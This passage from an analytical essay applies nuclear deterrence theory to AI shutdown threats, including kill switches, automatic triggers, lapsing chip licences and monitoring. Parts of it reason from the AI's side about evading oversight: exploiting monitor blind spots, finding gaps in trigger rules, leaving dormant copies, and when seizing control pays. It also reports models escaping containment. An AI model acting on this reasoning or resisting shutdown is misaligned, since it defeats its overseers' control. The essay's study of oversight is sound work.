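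The target also has to know about the anger. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment in which one player proposed how to split a dollar and the other could reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Before the proposal, the second player (in fact an actress) sent a demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, which people readily believe, her expression made no difference. An AI might learn about its operators' anger from their emails instead of their faces. But if it also learned that they decide by committee days later, after everyone has calmed down, their anger might not make the threat more credible.

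Anger has a further weakness as a guarantee, because it depends on surprise. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, study a game in which the first player can share, taking $7 and leaving $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, and then both get nothing. Dufwenberg and colleagues define frustration as the gap between what a player expected and the best that player can still get. A player who punishes from frustration behaves as if maximising

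own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money

where θ measures how strongly frustration turns into aggression. Somebody who expected $13 and can now get only $3 has a frustration of 10, and will punish if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.02. Somebody who expected the grab all along has a frustration of zero and takes the $3, however hot-tempered they are.

An AI that takes ten small steps therefore gives its operators time to get used to them, and the fourth unauthorised class of spending may not annoy anyone. But the same theory gives people a reason to announce the limit publicly. If both sides believe the threat, the people making it expect compliance and will be angrier without it. Dufwenberg and colleagues found in an experiment that threats raised the rate of costly punishment and deterred grabbing.

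### A crisis that nobody controls

Doubts about figures, reputation and anger all concern what the operators would decide. Schelling's best-known answer to the problem, "the threat that leaves something to chance", takes part of that decision away from them. When the Soviet Union provoked a crisis, both sides put their forces on alert, and a false alarm, a panic or a misread movement could then start a war that neither had chosen. Even if the Russians were certain that no American president would calmly order a war, they had reason to be careful. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, and nobody on it knows exactly where they will slip.

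Suppose the operators discover the stolen administrator account but don't intend to shut down the country's payments. They revoke a batch of credentials, and some hospital software that relied on them stops. The cloud company that hosts the model worries about its liability and suspends service in one region. Grid engineers there take over manually and fail to keep the frequency stable. By evening the whole system is off, although nobody chose to incur S. If the AI thinks that one violation in eight would end like this, and that such collapses hardly ever happen otherwise, then q is above 12% even if the operators have no resolve to carry out a shutdown.

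Schelling argued that even an orderly government cannot foresee its own decisions in a crisis. The outcome may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be finished and how forcefully somebody argues. An official acting on delegated authority may also decide differently from the president. Even an AI that knew its operators' preferences perfectly would not know any of this in advance.

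This kind of threat also survives being defied. In the reputation model, one tolerated violation tells every later system that the operators are weak. But if the Russians caused a crisis and no war followed, Schelling thought they had little reason to revise their estimate of the danger, any more than somebody who survives one round of Russian roulette should conclude that it is safe. The risk does have to depend on the AI's conduct. If payments, hospitals and power are so entangled that the system could collapse in any week, r rises along with q and good behaviour earns the AI nothing. (Operators could instead build the chance in on purpose, with a randomised trigger, and accept some risk of a shutdown for no reason.)

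### Healey's five per cent

For much of the Cold War, the United States threatened nuclear retaliation for attacks on its allies, a policy strategists call extended deterrence. Denis Healey, who became Britain's defence secretary in 1964, said that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes the remark and disputes it. By the formula, a threat that is 5% credible deters a target with more than nineteen times as much to lose as to gain. That ratio is plausible for a Soviet leader weighing West Germany against a nuclear war.

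Allies need more certainty than an adversary does because retaliation would come too late to save them. A Japanese participant in one discussion told Santoro and Glosserman that he was confident Washington would respond to a North Korean attack, but added, "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." Hospital patients are in much the same position. A threat credible enough to deter the AI might not reassure them at all, and operators under public pressure could promise a far more certain shutdown than deterrence requires.

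Santoro and Glosserman argued that the remark's limits were clear by 2016. North Korea, China and Russia were carrying out provocations too small to bring a military response, such as turning sandbars into islands with airfields. A smaller violation has a smaller g, which lowers the threshold. But q can fall even faster than the threshold, because hardly anyone would risk a great war over a sandbar, or a national shutdown over one fuel contract.

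The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, but this is weak evidence that a 5% threat works. Soviet leaders may not have wanted to invade. Even if they did, a threat that fails fairly often can still go decades without failing. If deterrence had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have a 45% chance of lasting forty years. Operators whose AI has behaved well for ten years will likewise struggle to tell whether the threat deterred it, whether it never wanted to cross the line, or whether it is waiting for S to rise.

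### Smaller and cheaper shutdowns

Healey did not want NATO to depend on the 5%. In an interview with WGBH, he described the doctrine of flexible response, which he had helped develop in the 1960s. NATO would hold out with its conventional forces for as long as it could and turn to nuclear weapons only when defeat was close. It would then escalate one step at a time, so that the Russians could stop after any step.

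Operators can do something similar. In the ten-step example, a full shutdown at a cost of 20 stopped being worth carrying out after the third step. Suppose that suspending the AI's authority to spend money would end the encroachment and cost only 2. L stays above 2 until after the ninth step, so the operators would be willing to suspend that authority at almost any point, and the AI should expect them to do so after the first step. The AI would lose less from a suspension than from a shutdown, but a likely small loss can deter better than an unlikely large one. If g is 1, a 90% chance of losing 1 makes crossing worth −0.8, while a 10% chance of losing 9 makes it worth 0.

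An early, mild response also gives the AI information. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that when states have failed to agree where a line lies, a rival can learn from a limited act of sabotage that it has crossed it. Similarly, a suspended credential is evidence that the operators noticed and were willing to act, and q depends on both.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out a series of escalating responses to an AI that deliberately undermines human control. They begin with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, then progress to cutting networks and denying the AI computing power, and end with shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid extinction. He also proposes reducing the harm that the later steps would cause, through more resilient food and medicine supplies and redundant power. Leaders are more likely to authorise a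 shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and he expects an AI planning a takeover to take this into account.

Rehearsals and fallback services work the same way. If they narrowed the AI's range for S from 5–35 to 5–15, q would rise from 23% to 70%. Santoro and Glosserman recommend that the United States practise its responses openly, and they cite Herman Kahn's advice that the best way to look willing is to be willing. But a rehearsal can backfire. If the hospitals fail within an hour of switching to paper, the AI learns that S is high, so rehearsing helps only if the operators then fix what went wrong. Making shutdown less damaging can also weaken the assurance, because operators who can easily do without a system may retire it for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

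Ladders have problems too. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the restrictions end. Even without copies, an adaptive adversary can use the time spent on the lower steps to prepare for the higher ones. People may also be unwilling to take even the lowest step. Healey told WGBH that NATO's European members could not agree on any actual use of nuclear weapons, even nuclear land mines in mountain passes where he thought they would do no collateral damage.

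### When the AI predicts people well

An AI that reads its operators' contingency plans may learn exactly what figure they will use for S. In the earlier example, S ranges from 5 to 35 and L is 12. An AI with a 10% threshold always complies while it is unsure of S, but once it knows the figure, it complies only in the 23% of cases where S is below 12. An AI with a 50% threshold always crosses while it is unsure, but complies in those 23% of cases once it knows. Better prediction therefore hurts people mainly when the AI has a lot to lose, which is also when a doubtful threat would have worked best.

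Predicting its operators helps an AI less when their threat leaves something to chance, because the operators themselves don't know how a crisis would unfold. But an AI that understood how such crises spread could still choose a violation unlikely to start one, or behave reassuringly once one had begun.

### When one success is worth everything

The threshold is low only if g is small compared with k. If a single successful violation would put the AI permanently beyond the reach of any shutdown, g could include everything it wants for as long as it runs. With g at 91 and k at 9, the AI would commit the violation unless it saw at least a 91% chance of shutdown, so Healey's 5% would not deter it. The Soviet Union's position was different, because taking West Berlin could not have made it permanently safe from retaliation.

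Still, a violation worth that much to the AI would usually do people great harm as well, so L would be enormous and the operators would have strong reason to act. The danger is greatest when they don't recognise how serious the violation is. An AI that copies itself to an outside server gains a great deal, but its operators may mistake the copying for a routine backup, estimate L at close to zero and not respond.

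### When heavy penalties weaken auditing

A frightening enough penalty may seem to make up for a low chance of detection. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, show how this can go wrong when the people or systems doing the checking respond to incentives too. In their model, a solver produces answers and may gain something by cheating, while an auditor decides whether to check them. The penalties are training rewards, not shutdowns. In equilibrium,

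audit rate = gain from cheating / penalty gap

where the penalty gap is the difference between the solver's reward for passing and its reward when caught. If the gain from cheating is 1 and the gap is 2, the auditor checks half the answers. If the gap is 10, it checks a tenth of them. The heavier penalty doesn't make the solver more honest, because the auditor relaxes until cheating is just worthwhile again. The share of honest answers depends only on the auditor's own rewards:

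honest share = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If the auditor gains 10 for catching a dishonest answer, loses 1 for each audit and loses 2 for a false alarm, three-quarters of the answers are honest, whatever the size of the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues note that this equilibrium is generally not stable, so a real solver and auditor might not settle there. In their experiments, they instead kept adjusting both sets of rewards, which reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%.

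The same could happen to operators who rely on a master switch. A monitoring team that believes no AI would risk provoking a national shutdown will find it hard to defend its budget, and q falls as the team shrinks. The problem gets worse if reporting a suspicion means halting the hospitals during an investigation, because the harm from a false alarm might then rise from 2 to 8, and the honest share would fall from 75% to 50%. If reporting only means suspending one credential for an afternoon, the team can report anything that looks odd.

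## The view that humans should bind themselves in advance

A doubtful threat may not stop an AI that has a great deal to gain from one violation. On this view, operators facing such a system should decide before any violation whether they would shut it down, and make it hard for themselves to back down. They would do this with what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement that prevents them from backing down or penalizes them for it.

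Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) contains the best-known illustration of how losing an option can help. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. One of them pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve.

In the two-move game, the humans lost 16 because the AI knew they would tolerate a violation. If they give up the option of tolerating one, the AI complies and the humans lose nothing.

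The device has to be strong enough to bind the humans after a violation has happened. At that point they would be better off by S − L, or 8, if they left the system on, so the device holds only if they would lose more than 8 by breaking it. A company that had posted a bond of 5 would forfeit it and leave the AI running, but a bond of 10 would hold. If S later rises to 40 while L stays at 12, the bond has to be above 28, so a device that was strong enough when people built it can become too weak even if no one changes it.

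The binding device doesn't have to be perfect. The AI in that game complied if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of shutdown, so a device with a 40% chance of holding when its makers try to escape it would be enough. But binding is also risky, because if the AI crosses the line anyway, the humans now lose 24 instead of 16. They come out ahead only if the chance of the AI crossing is below two in three, or below 8% if S is 200. Binding is therefore hardest to justify when shutdown would be most ruinous, even before counting shutdowns that start by accident.

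### Why the same people will want to break free

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the general problem its standard form, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time inconsistent if it is the best plan when people make it but no longer the best when they have to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of the paper's examples, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once people have built houses, though, the sensible choice is to protect them, so people who foresee this build despite the announcement.

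The operators want to lose as little as possible, both before and after a violation. Beforehand, a firm plan to shut down serves that aim because it may prevent the violation. Afterwards, the only thing left to prevent is L, which they can do by leaving the system on. This problem differs from weakness of will, and more resolute or clear-headed operators would still have it. Odysseus, by contrast, had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted.

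The flood plain example also resembles the way S grows. Suppose a government tells hospitals that they must keep fallback systems because it will shut down the AI if it has to and will not rescue anyone who is unprepared. Managers who doubt that the government will follow through will not spend money on those systems. Their lack of preparation then makes the shutdown too damaging to carry out, which proves their doubt correct.

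Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules instead of choosing the best policy each time, and that changing the rules should be slow and difficult except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could pass economic policy rules that would take effect only after two years. The emergency exception is a problem for a shutdown rule, because people will always be in an emergency when they want to suspend it.

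### Six devices

The devices below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Device | What binds | Who can undo it | How the AI would learn of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public promise | Embarrassment | Whoever made it | News reports, including those in its training data |
| Written company policy | Embarrassment, plus internal procedure | The company's board | The published text and its revisions |
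| Law requiring a shutdown | Courts and penalties | The legislature, or officials who decline to enforce it | The statute and the record of enforcement |
| Official with different incentives | The official's own interests | Whoever can dismiss or overrule the official | The official's past decisions |
| Automatic trigger | No human has to decide | Whoever can disable it or restart the system | Documentation, and seeing it stop other systems |
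| Permission that lapses | No human has to act | Whoever can renew the permission | The expiry date |

The details can change the order, since a law with a generous waiver may bind less than a minister's promise if breaking it would force the minister to resign. The minister can ignore the country's 8 and consider only whether resigning would be worse than presiding over the shutdown.

### What became of the promises to pause

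AI companies have already tried the two weakest devices on themselves. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy (2023) committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The promise covered new models, and the text stated that it did not alter current uses of Claude, the company's AI. Keeping it would therefore have been much less disruptive than turning off a system that runs hospitals.

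After several revisions, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A new safety roadmap contains public goals instead of hard commitments.

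The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In the terms used here, a lone pause would have a small L. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that government action had been slow and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The capability thresholds had also proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high.

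The announcement also has evidence in favour of written policies. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards against its AI helping with chemical and biological weapons. It activated those safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. The policy therefore worked while compliance was manageable, and the company changed it before reaching the levels at which compliance might have meant stopping. Time inconsistency predicts roughly this pattern, but an honest company might also act this way on discovering that its first plan was bad. An outsider or an AI would struggle to tell which explanation was right.

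The remaining commitment to pause is conditional. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company will delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, no competitor will soon have one, and it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay to match competitors if it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models have strong safety measures. Both conditions cover cases in which a delay would set it back relatively little against competitors. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances, but that freedom does not strengthen a threat to do so.

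Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give any advance notice, compared with Kydland and Prescott's two years. The policy has had nine versions in under three years, though most of the changes were minor.

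People outside the company had taken the promise as binding. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, one reader recalled employees telling them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The reader objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of framework to change dramatically, and that he had written about "escape clauses" for when a less careful competitor was close behind. A board member quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* used the same image for what the new system avoids. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers called all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

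That is too strong, given the safeguards of 2025. But a company keeps more credibility by writing an escape clause in advance than by rewriting its promise later, even though the clause makes the promise look weaker. An AI that reads "we will shut you down unless S exceeds 30" knows which threats to take seriously. If an AI has instead seen a company drop an unconditional promise, it may discount the company's other promises, including its assurances.

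### Laws and officials

A law is binding only if it requires a shutdown rather than allowing one. Under the bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, officials could decide not to. A binding law would have to name the violation, the system and the deadline, and Frazier finds that one question still unsettled is what a kill switch would turn off.

Congress has tried this kind of self-binding on its own budget. The Budget Control Act of 2011 scheduled automatic spending cuts that members of both parties disliked, to force a committee to agree on something better. The committee failed to agree, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months, let them begin in March 2013, and softened them in later budget deals. Congress did carry out a threat against itself that it had hoped to avoid, which is more than backward induction would predict. But the cuts were spread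 over years, which gave Congress time to relent. A national AI shutdown would do much of its damage within days, and a parliament in a hurry can pass an emergency act to reverse it in a single day.

Delegation leaves the decision with a carefully chosen human. Schelling noted that extortionists hire thugs and sadists to collect for them because the target can believe that such people will carry out threats their employer might not. Kenneth Rogoff developed a milder version for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). A government tempted to allow inflation can do better by appointing a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, though not one who cares only about inflation.

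An official might weigh the harm from the AI's violations (L) more heavily than the harm from a shutdown (S). If S is 20 and L is 12, a weight of 1.7 on L is enough to make that official shut the system down. An official with a weight of 10 would do so for any violation with an L above 2, which would deter the AI but also let small violations disrupt the country's hospitals. Rogoff's central banker presents the same trade-off, since a banker who is fanatical about inflation is more credible but responds badly to unexpected events.

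The appointment binds the government only if it cannot overrule or dismiss the official before the shutdown is complete. Giving the official a fixed term and physical control of the switch helps. The AI would learn about the official mainly from past decisions, so an appointee with no record would deter it less than one with a long record of severe decisions. An AI that briefs the official every morning would have unusually good opportunities to change their mind.

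### OpenAI's halt system

An automatic trigger starts the shutdown when set conditions are met, without a new human decision. OpenAI adopted the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Under the arrangement Axios describes, an AI monitor reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

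This rule shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue, who have half an hour to make their case. It binds people more than an alarm alone would, although a person still has to pause the activity.

An automatic shutdown failed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and used it to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. People who expect a machine to act may be slower to act themselves, so an unreliable trigger could leave q lower than having no trigger.

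In November OpenAI described a new central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, they send its identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because earlier permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

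If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored. This stops an AI from escaping a shutdown by attacking Control Room, since a successful attack would also shut the AI down. It does little about human reluctance to shut the AI down, because the staff who can repair Control Room can presumably also decide what to restart.

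OpenAI set out its wider safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that models are trained without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That trigger is automatic and has a clear threshold. Control Room on its own mostly speeds up a decision, and it is binding only where the monitors may pause a job without asking.

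A fast trigger can still bind people indirectly, making a threat credible by getting the worst of the damage over before anyone meets to discuss it. Suppose that 15 of the 20 in S falls on the first day, when payments fail and hospitals have to find their paper forms, and that staying off after that adds only 5 more. Operators deciding beforehand compare 20 with an L of 12 and leave the AI on. If a trigger has already stopped it, they have lost the 15 whatever they do next, so they compare 5 with 12 and leave it off. But if the damage builds up evenly over twenty days, 19 is still to come after the first day, and they will turn the AI back on.

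None of this has yet happened where S is large. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and stopping one wastes computing time. The company has separate arrangements for taking down the models the public uses.

Axios also describes the Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt anything from a single request to an entire company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, and MuleSoft says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product makes a shutdown quicker and more precise, but it does not commit anyone to carrying one out, because the operator still has to give the order.

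### Permissions that run out

Every device described so far needs a person or a machine to start the shutdown. With a lapsing permission, the AI may run only until a fixed date and stops then unless someone renews the permission.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed hardware for this in 2024. As Axios summarises the plan, advanced AI chips would stop supplying computing power without a valid "operating license". Versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had the mechanism.

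If each licence lasted a month, an AI that locked its operators out of the building, or killed them, would lose its computing power within a month. To keep running, it would have to obtain the signing keys, find chips without the mechanism or persuade someone to renew the licence. An ordinary switch doesn't offer this protection, because someone has to be alive and able to reach it.

If operators are merely reluctant to shut a system down, requiring them to renew its licence helps less than it seems to. A single decision-maker for whom S is larger than L will renew for the same reason they would have declined to press a switch. The licence helps when several parties share the decision. Suppose that after a violation each of five bodies has an independent 20% chance of wanting a shutdown. The chance of a shutdown is about 1 in 3,000 if all five must agree to it, but 67% if all five must agree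 to renew the licence, because a single refusal is then enough.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain business records, is an example from American surveillance law. Congress gave the power an expiry date and renewed it many times. In March 2020 the House and the Senate each supported some form of renewal but did not agree on a text. The power lapsed, although a vote to abolish it would probably have failed.

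The five bodies can also withhold renewal from an AI that has behaved well. If each has a 2% chance of doing so at any renewal, a monthly licence has a 70% chance of lapsing within a year, and the AI has little reason to behave. Annual renewal cuts this to about 10%, but an AI that crosses the line the day after a renewal then has a year to benefit from it. Operators could instead stagger the expiry dates so that a tenth of the chips came up for renewal at a time. A refusal would then cause a partial shutdown that they could withstand.

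Such a scheme would most likely fail because renewal becomes routine. Someone who has to sign a renewal every month for a system that has never misbehaved will eventually write a script to do it. The system then runs by default again unless people act to stop it.

### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn considered an extreme form of self-binding. He imagined a computer, wired to sensors across the United States, that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, without any president having to decide. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine met most of these criteria, but he rejected it because a failure would kill too many people, too automatically. Almost everyone he asked agreed, apart from some scientists and engineers who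 had thought only about making deterrence as strong as possible.

He also considered using the machine against lesser provocations. The United States would publish a detailed list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected any breach. An automatic national shutdown triggered by any unauthorised contract has much the same design. Its rules would have to cover every serious violation and no trivial or ambiguous one, and the AI would study them closely for gaps.

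The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which people often call a doomsday machine, went on duty in 1985. It could launch command rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to its nuclear missiles. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the system still relied on human judgement. The leadership or the General Staff first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who would decide whether to launch. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

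Perimeter was closer to delegation than to an automatic trigger. Soviet officers wanted a person to make the final decision, even when they were planning for the destruction of their own state. The system guaranteed that somebody would be able to retaliate but not that they would, so it addressed capability more than will.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, and most people in the West learned of it only when the analyst Bruce Blair described it in the New York Times in 1993. A secret device cannot deter, because an adversary acts on what it believes. This is the central joke of Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. In Kahn's race, a driver who throws out his steering wheel unseen loses the ability to swerve but gives the other driver no new reason to do so.

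Perimeter may have had another purpose. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said it was meant to calm the country's own leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow a real attack, they could wait when a warning was ambiguous. Similarly, a trigger that covers the worst case might give operators time to investigate a strange payment. Unlike deterrence, this benefit does not depend on the AI knowing about the trigger.

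An AI that has read a trigger's code can be confident that the threat is real, but it can also look for violations that the code does not cover. Operators could instead reveal what the trigger does and demonstrate it on test systems without revealing how it detects a violation, though the AI may then suspect a bluff.

### Ways out

Engineers have good reasons to put manual overrides on automatic systems, but an override gives humans back the option they tried to remove, which is calling off the shutdown. Its effect on the commitment depends on how long it takes compared with the shutdown. If three officials in different cities need two days to cancel a shutdown that finishes in a minute, the override is useful mainly for restarting the system. If one person can cancel the shutdown from a laptop, that person still decides whether it happens.

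The humans who built the trigger can also renegotiate with the AI. Suppose the AI in the two-move game signs the first contract, which makes the humans lose 4, and then offers to sign no more if they disable the trigger. If they believe it and agree, they lose 4 instead of 24. The AI keeps its contract, worth perhaps 1 to it, instead of losing 10 in a shutdown or getting 0 for complying. Both sides prefer the deal, so an AI that expects the deal will sign the first contract. The offer also reduces L to zero, so the humans most want to disable the trigger when the AI offers to stop.

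Much of the pressure for an override could come before any violation. The AI can give true arguments to the banks and hospitals that would oppose a shutdown anyway, such as that some patients would die. If the operators have come to rely on the AI to model the grid and the hospitals, it may also be the only party able to estimate S, in which case they would be asking it how much harm its own shutdown would do.

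Finally, a trigger that watches for subtle violations will probably need an AI to run it. Axios reports a test of the monitoring that Anthropic described in its risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor caught 8 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 every time. An AI choosing among the 40 at random would face a substantial risk of detection. But if it knew which 20 the monitor always missed, it could choose one of those, and human resolve could not raise its q above zero. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

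If the monitor comes from the same family of models as the system it watches, it may share that system's blind spots or even its aims, and the operators would then need a credible threat against the monitor too. A simple mechanical rule, such as stopping any job that contacts a forbidden address, avoids this problem, but it can catch only violations that a simple mechanism can detect.

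## The view that threats are the wrong tool

An AI that believes a shutdown threat has reason to avoid the behaviour that would trigger a shutdown, but also to take away its operators' ability to shut it down. Operators who commit in advance to a shutdown strengthen both reasons. On this view, they would do better to give the AI less reason to fight them. They could assure it that good behaviour will keep it running, trade with it, or build it so that a shutdown does not frustrate its aims.

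### How the risk of shutdown provokes

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out when an AI would gain by seizing control. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do.) In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 for every time step it runs. Its discount factor is 0.99, so it values a reward one step away at 99% of the same reward now, and running for ever is worth 100 to it. While it obeys, there is a fixed chance at each step that humans will turn it off for good. If it seizes control, it loses a one-off amount of reward, C, misses that step's reward and then runs for ever, which is worth 99 − C.

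With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, obeying is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. The AI therefore gains 48.75 − C by seizing control, and would do so even if C were 48 steps of reward. With no chance of shutdown, obeying is worth 100. The AI would then lose 1 + C by seizing control, so it would be worse off even if C were zero. An impatient AI also has less reason to seize control. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not do so even if it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step.

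The 1% does not depend on anything the AI does, and seizing control always succeeds. In the terms used earlier, this AI faces an r of 1% per step and a q of zero. The model therefore shows what happens when assurance is missing, and it leaves out threats that apply only to misbehaviour. Such a threat is easy to add. If the operators have a chance q of stopping an attempt and shutting the AI down, a costless attempt is worth 99(1 − q). They deter it if that is less than the value of obeying:

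| Chance of shutdown per step while obeying | Value of obeying | q needed to deter a costless attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | none |
| 0.1% | 91 | about 8% |
| 1% | 50.25 | about 49% |
| 10% | 9.2 | about 91% |

Good assurance can achieve most of what a threat does. The table also shows a drawback of binding. If an automatic trigger's false alarms raised the routine risk from 0.1% to 1%, the operators would need a q of 49% instead of 8% for the same effect.

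A high S lowers r as well as q, because operators are slow to retire a system they depend on. But it gives them a reason to keep the services running, not to keep the particular AI that provides them. If a newer model can take over payments, hospitals and power dispatch in a weekend, operators can retire the old one with little disruption, and it faces as much risk as if S were low.

Saklakov then lets the humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, there is no peaceful equilibrium, because humans who know this will shut it down first. If the AI would lose something, peace is possible, but only if the humans know that. Humans who wrongly suspect that an AI is dangerous have the same reason to shut it down as those whose suspicion is correct. Saklakov adds that checking whether the suspicion is correct may be impractical,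 because calculating the best plan for a complex system can take far too much computation.

### Why a deal might fail

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so two rational enemies should be able to find a deal that both prefer to war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this bargaining model from international relations to AI systems of roughly human ability. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what the sides are fighting over, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects to get 40% of the original total from war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. But if each side puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each expects 56%. Those shares add up to 112%, so no split can give both sides what they expect from war.

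Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, and there have been no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. People may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see nothing to negotiate about. Each side has reason to bluff, and bluffing may have more effect when AI capabilities are so hard to measure.

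Even if the two sides agree about their chances of winning, they may not trust a deal to last. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of winning this year but will have a 60% chance next year. Humans can expect 0.64 if they fight now. If they wait, the AI can demand at least 0.48, which leaves them at most 0.52. It could promise to take less, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. This gives humans a motive for preventive war, as Israel had when it attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that foresees this has a motive to strike first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI ability would make the problem worse.

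The same reasoning applies to a shutdown threat that is losing its credibility. Suppose L is 12 and S is 10 this year but will be 20 next year. The operators know this is their last chance for a worthwhile shutdown, so they may act on weaker evidence than they would otherwise accept. The AI is therefore at most risk of being shut down just before it becomes indispensable.

An AI's off-switch is difficult to bargain over because, as Goldstein points out, any compromise about the switch shifts the balance of power that the compromise depends on. An AI that agrees to keep the switch also agrees to be weaker in every later negotiation.

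Once a conflict had begun, it could also be hard to contain. Human enemies often limit their wars to boundaries both sides recognise, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians. Humans and an AI may lack such boundaries, because the AI may have no civilians or cities of its own to protect and its data centres may be inside human cities. This is a problem for the small, escalating responses that make shutdown threats less damaging to carry out. Operators may suspend one credential as a warning, and the AI may mistake it for the first stage of a complete shutdown.

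Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow and perhaps giving AI systems a physical territory, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing "price lists", which might match each human city to a computing cluster. Operators could publish a more modest list, under which an AI that makes one unauthorised payment loses its spending authority for a week.

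### Giving the AI something to lose

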